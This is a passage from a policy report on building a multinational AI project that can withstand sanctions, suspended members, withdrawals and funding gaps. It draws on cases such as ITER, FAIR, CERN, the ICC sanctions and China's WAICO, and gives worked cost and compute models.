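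A friendly government cannot easily change this. In August 2018 the European Union forbade its companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran, but the French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project that same month. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing, so losing them would have hurt it far more than leaving Iran. B's government could likewise order its banks to accept E's money, but it might not be able to protect them from A.

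### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

A government can also disrupt an international body that it never joined. The United States is not one of the International Criminal Court's 125 member states. On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people working for the court, citing its actions against the United States and Israel. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, first, and by the end of the year it had also sanctioned two other prosecutors and eight judges. Americans who deliberately provide services to them risk up to 20 years in prison.

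Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped serving the court as a whole. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, said that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France.

The court had prepared by paying staff three months' salary in advance. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source suite from a company owned by the German government. The court has kept working, but the sanctions applied only to individuals. If the United States had sanctioned the whole institution, the court would have needed a new software supplier immediately.

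A joint AI project would find it harder to adapt, because leading chips come from very few companies, whereas several suppliers make office software. Sanctions on one person could also do more damage if that person held the only login to a critical system. The project should avoid tying encryption keys, shut-off permissions or administrator rights to anyone's commercial account, and it should name a deputy from a different country for each person who holds them.

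### Russia in three research projects

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested three large research facilities in the European Union that Russia was helping to pay for. European XFEL, near Hamburg in Germany, produces extremely short X-ray flashes for studying molecules and materials. FAIR, a particle accelerator centre in the German city of Darmstadt, was still under construction. The third was ITER, a fusion reactor in France.

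| | ITER | European XFEL | FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | International organisation | German company | German company |
| Russia's share of construction | About 9% | About 27% | About €178 million promised |
| Russian equipment still due in 2022 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Named in the EU's exemption | Yes | No | No |
| What happened | Russia stayed and kept delivering | Cooperation stopped, but Russia kept its shares | Cooperation stopped, and the others had to replace Russian equipment |

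In April 2022 the European Union banned public support for Russian state-owned bodies but exempted cooperation under the ITER Agreement. Russia's ring-shaped magnet for ITER left St Petersburg on 1 November 2022. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, so the other members could not have removed Russia under its terms even if they had all wanted to.

Russia had provided about 27 percent of European XFEL's €1.25 billion construction cost, or about €340 million at 2005 prices. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's main research organisations recommended freezing work with Russian state institutions. European XFEL then suspended its cooperation with them. The Kurchatov Institute remained its Russian shareholder, but the institute's votes and its payments towards running costs were in doubt. Suspending cooperation did not settle the ownership of the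 institute's shares, because German law lets this type of company cancel an owner's shares only if the company's articles allow it.

ITER's need for Russian parts does not by itself explain why it kept Russia, because FAIR needed Russian parts too. A Russian institute in Novosibirsk was making magnets and other equipment for FAIR, and Russia had promised more money than any country except Germany. Germany stopped the cooperation anyway, and the remaining partners decided to open the facility in stages, partly because of the loss.

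Legal form does not fully explain the difference either. CERN is a treaty organisation like ITER, yet it let its agreements with Russia expire in 2024. CERN's members only had to decline to renew them, because Russia was never a full member.

The host's policy probably mattered most. The European Union is ITER's host member and wrote both the sanctions and the exemption. It also shares ITER with China and India, which had not sanctioned Russia and probably would not have supported removing it. At European XFEL, every other shareholder came from Europe, and a German research centre held more than half of the shares. Three cases are too few to separate these causes with confidence, but they suggest that founders should ask for an exemption in each host's law, because being needed did not protect Russia's place at FAIR.

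### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), founded by China, already includes several states under heavy sanctions. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela were among the 29 countries that signed its agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Iran and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* also includes Myanmar.

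*外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that there were 38 founding members by November and that China was the first to ratify. China's legislature held the vote on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

According to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a member can withdraw from the WAICO agreement by giving at least one year's written notice, but it must still settle what it owes, including its annual contributions. He describes no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. If the agreement has none, the default rules of treaty law apply, and the other members could remove Russia only after a serious breach of the agreement and by unanimous consent.

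WAICO's council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. At least 26 of the 38 members, or two-thirds, must attend. If only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision. The members under sanctions are too few to block a decision on their own, although other governments might side with them.

WAICO is not yet a joint AI project as defined here. Its planned work is training, joint research and matching countries that need AI services with those that supply them, according to 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). According to the same report, membership will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties. The charter limits WAICO to civilian AI, but that would do little to protect it from sanctions, because a data centre that trains a medical model can also train a military one.

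Suppose WAICO built a shared data centre in Malaysia, which is a member, and filled it with American chips. Under the rules of November 2026, sending the chips there would require an American licence, as would providing a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Russia or Iran. WAICO would have to exclude those companies or give up the chips.

If WAICO built the data centre in Shanghai with Chinese chips, the United States would find it much harder to cut off. But the other members would depend on China as host, chip supplier and founder, and using Chinese chips might breach American export rules.

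Sanctions would also complicate payments. WAICO can accept money from governments, companies and individuals as well as annual contributions from members. The European Union cut several large Russian banks off from the payment messaging system SWIFT in March 2022, and the United States bars American banks from most business with Iran. Members could pay in yuan through China's payment system, but a bank in Brazil or Indonesia with customers in the United States might still refuse to send money to a project that served sanctioned institutions.

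The notice period could trap such a member in the treaty. If the United States threatened Malaysian companies with penalties for using the shared centre, the companies might have only days to stop, but Malaysia would remain bound for at least a year and would still owe its contributions.

WAICO's members might not agree on which UN sanctions are in force. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of earlier UN sanctions on Iran. The sanctions came back into force in late September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Members of a shared project would need to agree in advance who decides whether UN sanctions are in force, since these are the only sanctions that clearly override the project's treaty.

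### Suspending a member without expelling it

It is often unclear how long sanctions will last, and they sometimes end after a change of government. A joint AI project therefore needs a way to suspend dealings with a member without dividing the project's property or losing the member permanently. The Council of Europe used such a rule on 25 February 2022, when it suspended Russia's right to take part in its main bodies. Russia remained a member and was still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Council expelled it three weeks later.

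For the example project, the treaty could list in advance what stops and what continues.

| Subject | From the first day of a suspension |
|---|---|
| New weights and training code | Stop |
| New chips and spare parts | Stop |
| Use of existing models | Stops, except for hospitals and similar public services on an agreed list |
| Votes | Stop, except on changes to the member's own property |
| Contributions | Continue at half the usual rate, into escrow |
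| Ownership of equipment | Does not change |
| Warnings about dangerous models, stolen weights and security flaws | Continue in both directions |
| Inspections and secrecy duties | Continue |

Transfers of weights and chips stop at once because the project cannot take back a copied model and may never recover a delivered chip. Warnings continue because a dangerous model in E could harm every other member. They would still need a legal exemption, because American sanctions law generally exempts published information, but a confidential report on how to disable a model's safeguards may count as technical help.

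The list is easier to apply to E than to a host. If B, a host, were suspended, project chips and perhaps readable weights would already be in its territory. The other members would have to withhold B's keys and permissions on the first day, and the clause's effectiveness would depend on the technical protections at B's sites.

#### Who decides

The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* let the bank suspend a member that fails to meet its obligations. Suspension requires a majority of the governors, who each represent one country, and those governors must also hold a majority of the votes, so a few large shareholders can't suspend a country alone. A suspended country automatically loses its membership after a year unless the same majority restores it to good standing. Czechoslovakia lost its membership this way in 1954, after failing to pay part of its subscription.

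Automatic removal suits a member that refuses to pay, but it suits E much less, because E wants to pay and its bank won't send the money. A suspension over sanctions should instead end after a year unless the other members renew it.

A member should not vote on its own suspension, but excluding only E may not be enough. If votes were weighted by contribution, A, B, C and D would have 92 percent between them, and a two-thirds majority would require about 61 percent. A and B together have 65 percent, so they could suspend E over the objections of C and D. Giving each remaining member one vote and requiring three of the four would be fairer, because A would have to persuade two others that its sanctions should become the project's policy.

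If A failed to persuade them, its companies would still have to obey A's law. E would keep its vote and its access to the sites in B and C, and A would owe the project compensation for any duties it could not perform. The project might struggle to collect this from a member that supplies the chips.

#### Exemptions and standing licences

Founders should obtain exemptions before anyone needs them, because a government preparing sanctions has little time to think about a research project. US space cooperation with Russia offers good precedents. In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the space station. On 24 February 2022, the US Commerce Department decided to refuse most licences for technology exports to Russia, but to review applications involving government space cooperation case by case.

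A standing licence offers more certainty than a promise to consider applications. In December 2022 the US Treasury added general licences to many of its sanctions programmes for the official business of named international organisations, including UN agencies, so they do not have to apply for each payment. A joint AI project should ask each member to name it in similar licences, and ask A to cover the project's banks, shippers and cloud suppliers by category, since those companies will be the first to decide whether to serve the project.

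Licences for model access would also need clear technical limits. In June 2026, the United States cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models through an order sent as a letter to one company. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department could instead publish the technical characteristics that concern it, so all developers would know the limits. A licence for the project could then cover every model below those limits and require a new decision only for stronger ones.

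#### Payment through escrow

During a suspension, a neutral bank would hold E's contributions in escrow. The treaty should count these as payments to the project, so that E does not lose its votes or membership because a bank refused its money. If E paid at half the usual rate for two years, the account would hold €0.8 billion. The project could not spend the money while it was in escrow, so the other members would have to cover the gap. When the sanctions ended, the project would receive the money and E would regain its access. If E left instead, the money would go into E's exit account.

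An escrow account still depends on the governments that permit it. In September 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could use it only for food, medicine and similar goods. After the Hamas attack on Israel the next month, American officials agreed with Qatar to block Iran's access. The account should therefore be in a country that neither side can easily pressure, although few countries with large banks would fully qualify. A should also give written permission before the first payment.

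### The case against exemptions

Sanctions are meant to penalize aggression, and each exemption weakens the penalty. A government planning an invasion could read the project's treaty and see what it would keep. Critics can point to ITER, where Russia has kept its seat and its right to the project's knowledge throughout the war and can cite both as proof that it is not isolated. An exemption for one project also encourages other industries to ask for their own.

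Much of this depends on who benefits. The magnet Russia delivered to ITER would have been expensive to replace, so blocking the delivery would have hurt the other members as well. Russia's continued access to ITER's results is harder to defend. The proposed list would let money and warnings reach the project but stop weights, code and chips from reaching E. E would lose most of what it joined for and would still have to pay.

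Without an exemption, governments may also hesitate to impose sanctions. If sanctions on E could stop a training run or start a dispute over chips worth billions of euros, B and C would have a reason to oppose them. A suspension prepared in advance would let them act within days and know the cost.

The exemptions would still weaken the sanctions somewhat. E's hospitals would keep using the project's models, which saves E's government some money, and officials could misuse that access for other work. The members should therefore review the exemptions regularly. They could vote every six months, which is how often the European Union renews its main economic sanctions on Russia. Exemptions for hospitals would lapse unless a majority renewed them, while warnings about dangerous models would continue without a vote.

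## Paying for a lost member's share

While a suspended member's money sits in escrow, the other members have to cover its share or spend less. When a member leaves for good, they face the same choice for longer. If the leaver paid a share s of the budget, and the budget and the proportions between the others stay the same, every other member's payment rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

B pays a quarter of the example project's budget, so its exit would raise the remaining members' payments by a third. Losing E would raise them by 9 percent, and losing A by 67 percent.

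In MacAskill's plan for an AGI project, the United States holds 52 percent. The formula implies that its exit would multiply the other members' payments by 2.1. This estimate is too low because, although Forethought's text of the plan has members invest in proportion to their equity, it reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing, which apparently pay nothing for it. If later members had bought the whole 23 percent on offer, the remaining paying members would pay 2.4 times as much. If none had joined yet, the eight remaining founders would pay 4.5 times as much.

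### How one exit causes others

The remaining members will pay more only if the project is still worth it to them. Suppose A, C, D and E value the project at €5.5, €1.9, €1.7 and €1.0 billion a year. All amounts in the table are in billions of euros a year.

| Member | Value of the project | Payment before B leaves | After B leaves | After C and E leave too | If a reserve covers half of B's share |
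|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.33 | 7.69 | 4.67 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.50 | 2.00 | – | 1.75 |
| D | 1.7 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.31 | 1.40 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.07 | – | 0.93 |

After B leaves, C and E would pay more than they gain, so both leave. A and D could have accepted the first increase, but the second raises their payments well above what the project is worth to them, so they leave as well.

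The project collapses even though the four remaining members together value it at €10.1 billion a year and it costs €10 billion. They could save it without a reserve if A paid €5.45 billion, C €1.88 billion, D €1.68 billion and E €0.99 billion. But to agree on those figures, each government would have to disclose how much it gains, and each has a reason to understate its gain.

If a reserve pays half of B's share (€1.25 billion a year), all four remaining members stay. A quarter of B's share is the minimum needed, because E leaves if its payment rises by more than 25 percent. A slightly smaller reserve would keep none of them. With €0.5 billion a year, only E would leave at first, but its exit would raise the bills of A, C and D above what they gain, so they would leave too.

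In the model, members look at one year at a time, know exactly what they gain and never bargain over their shares, and the project is worth as much without B as with it. That last assumption is too optimistic, since B takes 30 percent of the compute when it leaves. On the other hand, the model leaves out exit charges and notice periods, which make leaving less attractive. A year's notice would slow the chain of withdrawals, but it might also start the chain earlier, because C and E may give notice on the same day as B if they can see what is coming.

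A reserve has to last until other money arrives, and if it runs out sooner, it only postpones the chain. After the break with Russia, Germany took about a year to promise more money to FAIR, the accelerator centre in Darmstadt. ITER waited more than four years for new members after the United States left. The example project would therefore need a reserve of at least €0.6 billion if other money took one year to arrive, and €2.5 billion if it took four.

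### Ways to fill the gap

| Instrument | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve fund | All members in advance, including the one that later leaves | The money does no research while it waits |
| Callable capital | The remaining members, and the leaver if its promise outlasts its membership | A government may refuse to pay when the call comes |
| Capped step-up duty | The remaining members | It raises the bills that can start a chain of exits |
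| Prepaid contributions | Each member, earlier than otherwise | Many governments can only commit money a year at a time |
| Exit payment | The leaver | A hostile leaver may not pay |
| Borrowing | Future members and customers | The debt can outlast the models it paid for |
| Replacement member | The newcomer | Finding one can take years |
| Building in stages | Those who wanted the later stages | The later stages may never come |

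The United Nations has had a reserve of this kind, its Working Capital Fund, since 1946, and uses it to pay bills while waiting for members' contributions. In October 2019 the secretary-general warned that the UN might run out of cash. The fund was then $150 million, while the United States alone owed about $1 billion. A reserve should therefore be large enough to cover the biggest member that might realistically leave. In the example project that member is probably B, because no affordable reserve could replace A's €4 billion a year for long.

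Callable capital is money that members promise in advance and pay only when the project calls for it. Members of the World Bank's main lending arm have paid in only about 7 percent of the capital they subscribed. The bank can call for the rest if it cannot repay its own lenders. A country that leaves remains liable for loans the bank made while it was a member. An AI project could similarly ask each member to promise one extra year's contribution, payable if it leaves. B's promise would be worth €2.5 billion, provided B honoured it. But the World Bank's callable capital mainly reassures lenders, and because it has never been called, it offers little evidence of whether governments would pay for a project that is losing members.

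Under a step-up duty, the remaining members must raise their payments when one of them stops paying. For example, if a member of the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, fails to pay its part of a capital call, the fund must ask the others for more, up to the limit each accepted when it joined. Members can also step up voluntarily. CERN's *Solidarity with Ukraine* reports that the laboratory's members agreed in 2022 to pay more so that it could waive Ukraine's contribution. This was an easy case because Ukraine is only an associate member and pays little. In the example project, the step-up cap would have to stay below 25 percent, because a higher one would drive E out.

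If members paid for a whole training run before it started, a departure could disrupt only the next one. Germany did something similar at FAIR in 2023, when it promised its part of the extra costs before most other members had promised theirs. But the project should avoid paying suppliers in a member state far in advance, because it may lose that money if the state leaves.

Exit payments shift the cost to the departing member, and the exit terms define what it owes. When Britain left the European Union, it agreed to pay its share of commitments the Union had made while Britain was a member. The British government first estimated the bill at £35–39 billion. Britain had good reason to pay because it wanted a trade agreement with the same governments. A member that leaves in anger or under sanctions may have no such reason.

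Borrowing spreads the cost over later years. The European Investment Bank has financed part of CERN's collider upgrade, according to EIB's *Fiche récapitulative*. CERN has little to sell, so it must repay its loans mainly from members' future contributions, which a departure would reduce. An AI project could borrow against future sales of access to its models. If it borrowed €2.5 billion to cover B's share for one year, at 5 percent interest over five years, it would repay about €0.58 billion a year. If it borrowed the same amount three years in a row, repayments would reach €1.7 billion a year, and the models the loans paid for would be out of date before the last instalment. Borrowing therefore suits a short gap, such as the months before a new member's first payment.

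### ITER without the United States

ITER is the best example of a project that shrank, survived a large member's exit and later readmitted that member. The United States had designed the fusion reactor with the European Union, Japan and Russia. By 1998 the projected cost had passed $8 billion, and the partners decided to delay construction while they looked for savings, according to AIP. That year the US Congress ordered the government to withdraw. Physics World's *US rejoins ITER negotiations* (2003) dates the exit to 1999 and attributes it to cost.

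The partners had begun planning a cheaper machine while the United States was still a member. According to ITER's outline design report, the project's council asked for options at about half the original direct capital cost, with less demanding technical goals. The three remaining partners agreed on an outline design in January 2000. Physics Today's *Remaining ITER Partners Settle on an Outline Design for a Downsized Fusion* (2000) compares it with the original design.

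| | Original design | Smaller design |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost, in 1989 dollars | $5.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Main radius of the reactor | 8.1 m | 6.2 m |
| Plasma volume | 2,000 m³ | 840 m³ |
| Fusion power | 1,500 MW | 400 MW |
| Length of a standard burn | 1,000 seconds | 400 seconds |
| Energy produced for each unit of heating | No limit, because the reaction would sustain itself | 10 |

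The cost fell by 45 percent and the power by 73 percent, so the smaller reactor gave less than half as much power per dollar. The partners also gave up studying how years of radiation affect materials, work that might require a separate machine. But they kept the main purpose of learning enough to build a prototype power plant.

The smaller design saved more than was needed to cover the lost partner's share. If the four partners had split the original cost equally, each would have paid $1.45 billion, and after the American exit the remaining three would have paid $1.93 billion each. An equal share of the smaller design was $1.07 billion. In practice, the partners expected the host to pay at least a quarter of the construction cost and a share of the rest, and Russia to contribute 10–15 percent.

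The United States announced its return to ITER on 30 January 2003. The National Academies' *A Review of the DOE Plan for U.S. Participation in ITER* notes that the new design included changes American scientists had wanted, and that China and South Korea also joined. India joined in 2005, bringing the number of members sharing the cost to seven.

Neither the American money nor the savings proved reliable. The US government asked Congress for $160 million for ITER for 2008, but Congress provided only $10.7 million for related research and nothing for the American contribution. The United States remained a member and still owed its contributions. The project's cost also grew again. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* puts the first projection for construction at $10 billion, with increases of $5.2 billion in both 2016 and 2024. In 2000, ITER's director hoped to start the reactor around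 2013. ITER now expects full operation in 2039.

ITER was fairly easy to shrink because it was still only a design when the United States left. Nobody had poured concrete or ordered magnets for the larger reactor.

### FAIR without Russia

FAIR lost Russia during construction. *Umgang mit Mehrkosten im Rahmen des Projekts Facility for Antiproton and Ion*, the German government's August 2023 answer to questions from parliament about the extra costs, puts Russia's planned share at 17.45 percent, or €252.8 million. Russia had first promised €178 million, and the share was probably higher because the budget had grown. Under the formula, the other members would each have had to pay 21 percent more.

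FAIR's founding convention does not oblige members to cover extra costs, so the German federal government and the state of Hesse promised another €518 million in March 2023. This brought the total budget to about €3.3 billion, according to GSI's *Council decides about progress of the FAIR project* (2023). The council asked the other members for amounts in proportion to their shares. By August, Poland had promised €43.2 million, Slovenia €20.2 million, Romania €13.2 million and Finland €5.6 million. Poland's promise, more than half of what the four countries offered, depended on a decision to build an experiment outside the first stage. A host with a half-finished accelerator on its territory has much more to lose than the other members, so it will often end up paying their part of the extra costs.

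Russia's exit also created costs beyond its share. FAIR wrote off €27.2 million for cancelled contracts with Russian suppliers, according to its audited 2022 accounts in BDO's *Prüfungsbericht*. At the end of that year, work on the accelerator was 40 percent complete instead of the planned 60 percent, mainly because Russian deliveries had almost stopped. The first stage should cost about €240 million a year to run, of which Russia was due to pay 17.36 percent. Unless Russia returns or is replaced, the other members will have to cover about €42 million a year. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, remains a shareholder, and independent lawyers have found no legal grounds to exclude it, according to FAIR.

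The council responded by building less at first. An expert group had recommended completing the facility in steps, with a cost limit on the first step, according to GSI's *FAIR project evaluated by international group of experts* (2022). The council chose a stage called First Science, which includes the main ring accelerator and is due in 2028, with some experiments starting a year earlier. FAIR reordered the missing parts, mostly from European companies, and timed the purchases to meet the new dates (FAIR, 2023). In April 2026, the approved plan still ran to 2028 and left the rest of the facility for later, according to Blaurock's *FAIR Project Status* (2026).

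Rising costs, more than Russia's departure, were the reason for the cuts. They had already led the council to postpone three parts of the facility in 2020. A review commissioned in summer 2021 and presented in March 2022 found that even this reduced version needed €983 million more, almost four times Russia's whole share. In February 2026, a fire damaged the older accelerator that was to supply FAIR's first beams. heise online's *Particle accelerator FAIR* reports that the fire postponed the trial operation planned for that December, and that the total cost has reached about €4.3 billion. A project that is already over budget has little money to cover a departing member's share.

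### CERN's replacements for Russian parts

CERN had a much smaller gap to fill. It was preparing a major upgrade of its Large Hadron Collider, to which Russian institutes were contributing equipment. Mnich (2023), in *CERN Status and News*, set out what an end to the cooperation would cost:

| Missing contribution | Sum | Who covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts for the collider upgrade | 40 million Swiss francs | CERN, from its own budget |
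| Upgrades of two large detectors | 19.8 million francs, about 3.5 percent of their cost | The other partners in each detector |
| Running the experiments | 2.3 million francs a year, 4.4 percent of the total | The other funding agencies |
| People essential to the experiments | About 80 full-time posts | Not settled at the time |

The ATLAS detector team split the bill among the partners that worked on the affected component, while the CMS team spread it across the whole collaboration. ATLAS's method charges the partners who know the equipment and need it most, but it can overload a small group. CMS's method keeps each partner's increase small, which seems better for an AI project that depends on keeping its smallest members.

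By the formula, a loss of 4.4 percent raises the other payments by only 4.6 percent. CERN also had time to prepare. Its council announced more than two years in advance that it intended to end the cooperation, although it made the final decision less than a year before the end. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024) later put the cost of the replacement equipment at 50 million francs, spread over several years. CERN has since moved the start of the upgraded collider from 2029 to 2030, but it is unclear whether the loss of Russian parts contributed to the delay.

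### Would a smaller AI project still be worth having?

Unlike ITER's smaller reactor, an AI project has competitors that could make it pointless. A government may not want to pay for a model that is worse than one it can rent from a company.

The current cost of a competitive model is hard to estimate because developers seldom publish what their newest ones cost. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in late 2024, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Forethought's plan puts the cost of the largest run at $1 trillion by the end of the decade if past trends continue. The effect of a funding cut is easier to estimate in relative terms.

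In the formula by Ho and colleagues, a model's score rises by 0.168 points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of its training compute. The best score was rising by 0.55 points a year. A project that cuts its compute but keeps its methods can use these two numbers to calculate how far it falls behind its original plan.

| Compute left for the training run | Loss in score | Delay compared with the original plan |
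|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02 | 12 days |
| 75% | 0.05 | 1 month |
| 50% | 0.12 | 2.5 months |
| 22% (MacAskill's founders without the United States) | 0.25 | 5.5 months |

By this estimate, making each training run a quarter smaller does little harm, setting the project back by one month. Keeping the runs at full size and doing them less often would be worse. With a quarter less money, a project that trained a new model every 12 months could afford one only every 16 months. Its newest model would then be eight months old on average instead of six, a loss of two months.

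The estimate rests on test scores, but a small difference in score may matter a great deal for a difficult task. It also covers only a single cut. If the project's compute then stays level while its rivals' compute doubles every year, the project falls another two and a half months behind each year.

Cutting research could be worse than cutting the training run. Better methods accounted for 0.297 points of progress a year. If a quarter less research meant a quarter less progress, the project would fall about seven weeks further behind each year, though it could make up some of this by adopting published methods. The project should still shrink its largest run first and protect its experiments for as long as it can.

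How much delay a project can tolerate depends on its aim. The leading developers were only about four months apart by the same measure, so a project that sells its models could lose many customers if it fell one or two months behind. The same delay would hardly affect a project that serves hospitals and public offices. MacAskill's project would start with a larger margin, since he wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If the United States left and the other founders kept paying the same amounts, a run planned at three times the usual size would shrink to two thirds of the usual size, while one planned at ten times would still be twice the usual size. But the United States would probably become the main rival, and it would keep half of the project's compute.

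A finished AI model is useful even if the project runs out of money to train another, whereas a half-built reactor or particle accelerator produces nothing. The founders should therefore plan each model as a complete stage, with its own budget and a date on which members can decide whether to pay for the next one.

### A plan for B's departure

No single instrument can safely fill B's €2.5 billion gap, but three together could. Suppose the treaty caps the step-up at 16 percent, which would bring in €1.2 billion a year and raise E's payment to €0.93 billion. A €2 billion reserve covers part of the rest for three years, and the project gradually cuts its budget. The table is in billions of euros.

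| Year after B leaves | Higher payments | Reserve | Cut in the budget | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 9.7 |
| Second | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Third | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Fourth | 1.2 | 0 | 1.3 | 8.7 |

Under the proposed exit terms, a member has to stay for three years and then give a year's notice, so the project would have four years to build the reserve before anyone could lawfully leave. Building it would take €0.5 billion a year, which would add 5 percent to every payment. B would contribute a quarter of the reserve and should not get that money back. A default or a sanction could come sooner, so the members might also arrange a loan to cover the first years.

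The project has more than three years under the plan to find a replacement. The new member could be about half B's size, since €1.3 billion a year would restore the full budget. If nobody joined and the largest training run shrank by 13 percent along with the budget, the resulting model would be a little over two weeks behind the original plan. The project would still have to find another host for the 30 percent of its compute that B had hosted.

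## Protecting commitments against a change of government

The plan for B's departure treats B as a single actor that decides to leave. In practice, the government that signed the treaty may want to stay, lose an election, and hand over to a party that campaigned against the cost. The new government could undo B's commitment in four ways:

- Parliament could refuse the €2.5 billion in the next annual budget, as the US Congress did with most of its ITER money for 2008.
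- If B joined through an executive agreement, which a leader makes without a vote of the legislature, the next leader could cancel it with a letter.
- If B ratified a treaty, the government could denounce it, which means giving formal notice of withdrawal.
- B could remain a member and leave its dues unpaid.

Cutting funding is usually the fastest way for a new government to abandon a commitment. In August 2024, a month after winning an election, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. No treaty protected the money. Labour revived the Edinburgh project the following year, but it had lost many months.

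### Easy to make, easy to undo

| Legal form | What it takes to make | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| US executive agreement | The president's signature | The next president's signature |
| US agreement approved by law | A majority in both houses of Congress | Unsettled: presidents claim they can leave alone |
| US treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, notice from the president |
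| EU regulation | A Commission proposal and a qualified majority of governments | The same |
| EU treaty with other states | A decision of the governments, usually with the European Parliament's consent | In practice, the same |
| British treaty | The government's signature, and 21 sitting days in which Parliament can object | Notice from the government, unless leaving changes rights under British law |
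| British act of Parliament | A majority in Parliament | A majority in any later Parliament |

In the United States, a commitment can be easy to undo even if it was hard to make. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether he could. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* warns that courts may again leave such questions to the president and Congress. Congress can try to restrict withdrawal by law, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, though no court has tested the ban.

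The European Union is slower both to make commitments and to undo them. The supercomputer body EuroHPC rests on a regulation that the member governments adopted together. Repealing it would require a proposal from the Commission and, normally, the agreement of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the population. One election changes only one of those governments. The Union also sets its budget framework for seven years at a time. The disadvantage is that the Union is slow to leave an agreement it no longer wants. The Commission proposed leaving the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors, in July 2023, and the exit took effect almost two years later.

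Britain, as a parliamentary state, can change course fastest, because the government normally controls the majority that passes its budget and laws. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that ministers needed an act of Parliament to start leaving the European Union, but joining an AI project would probably not create the kind of individual rights that mattered in that case. If a member is a presidential state like the United States, the other members should therefore ask for a law that forbids withdrawal without a vote of the legislature. Such a law would add little in a parliamentary state, so there they should concentrate on securing its funding.

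### How often governments leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) has the best data on withdrawals. It uses news archives and other records to look for every exit since 1914 from organisations with a treaty, a secretariat, regular meetings and at least three member states. It counts 488 exits, including forced suspensions, across 534 organisations. Of these exits, 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or about 3.6 a year worldwide. The number has not risen in recent years, and about half of the states that withdrew later returned.

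If an average of 200 organisations existed at once, with 25 members each, each of those 5,000 memberships would have had a 0.07 percent chance of ending in a given year, compared with the 3 percent used in earlier calculations. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because newspapers probably missed some exits from obscure bodies.

Most of these organisations cost their members little, so their withdrawal rate is a weaker guide to expensive technical projects. CERN has lost two members, Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1968, in about 1,200 member-years (one member taking part for one year), a rate of 0.17 percent a year. ITER lost the United States in about 220 member-years, or 0.5 percent a year. ExoMars did far worse, losing two partners in ten years.

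At ITER's rate, a project with seven irreplaceable members would have a 70 percent chance of keeping them all for ten years, compared with 12 percent at the earlier rate of 3 percent. The earlier rate therefore looks pessimistic for formal withdrawals alone. However, a joint AI project could also lose members through sanctions, seizures and unpaid contributions, which don't count as withdrawals.

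According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, states are more likely to leave when their preferred policies diverge from other members' or when they are losing power relative to those members. A declining state has reason to bargain hard now because, unlike a rising one, it can't expect better terms by waiting. In an AI project, C might therefore be most tempted to threaten to leave when its own AI industry starts falling behind. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states were not more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers. They also find no consistent link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, although political scientists disagree about nationalism.

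Governments usually threaten to leave because they want something changed. By some calculations, they carry out only about 10 percent of these threats. The share may be higher for regional organisations. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits since 1945, although some of those exits may have come without a threat.

A member can also leave for reasons unrelated to the project. Canada left three organisations, on tourism, tropical timber and world exhibitions, after passing an austerity budget in the early 2010s. Most exits do not lead to others, but the loss of a powerful member can. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states followed by 2017. This resembles the chain of exits in the earlier funding model, although shared dissatisfaction could also explain the departures.

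International organisations usually survive the withdrawal of a member. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) finds no general link between withdrawals and an organisation's collapse, but it does find that the risk rises when founding members leave. This matters for a young AI project because almost all of its members would be founders.

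### Two votes in June 1993

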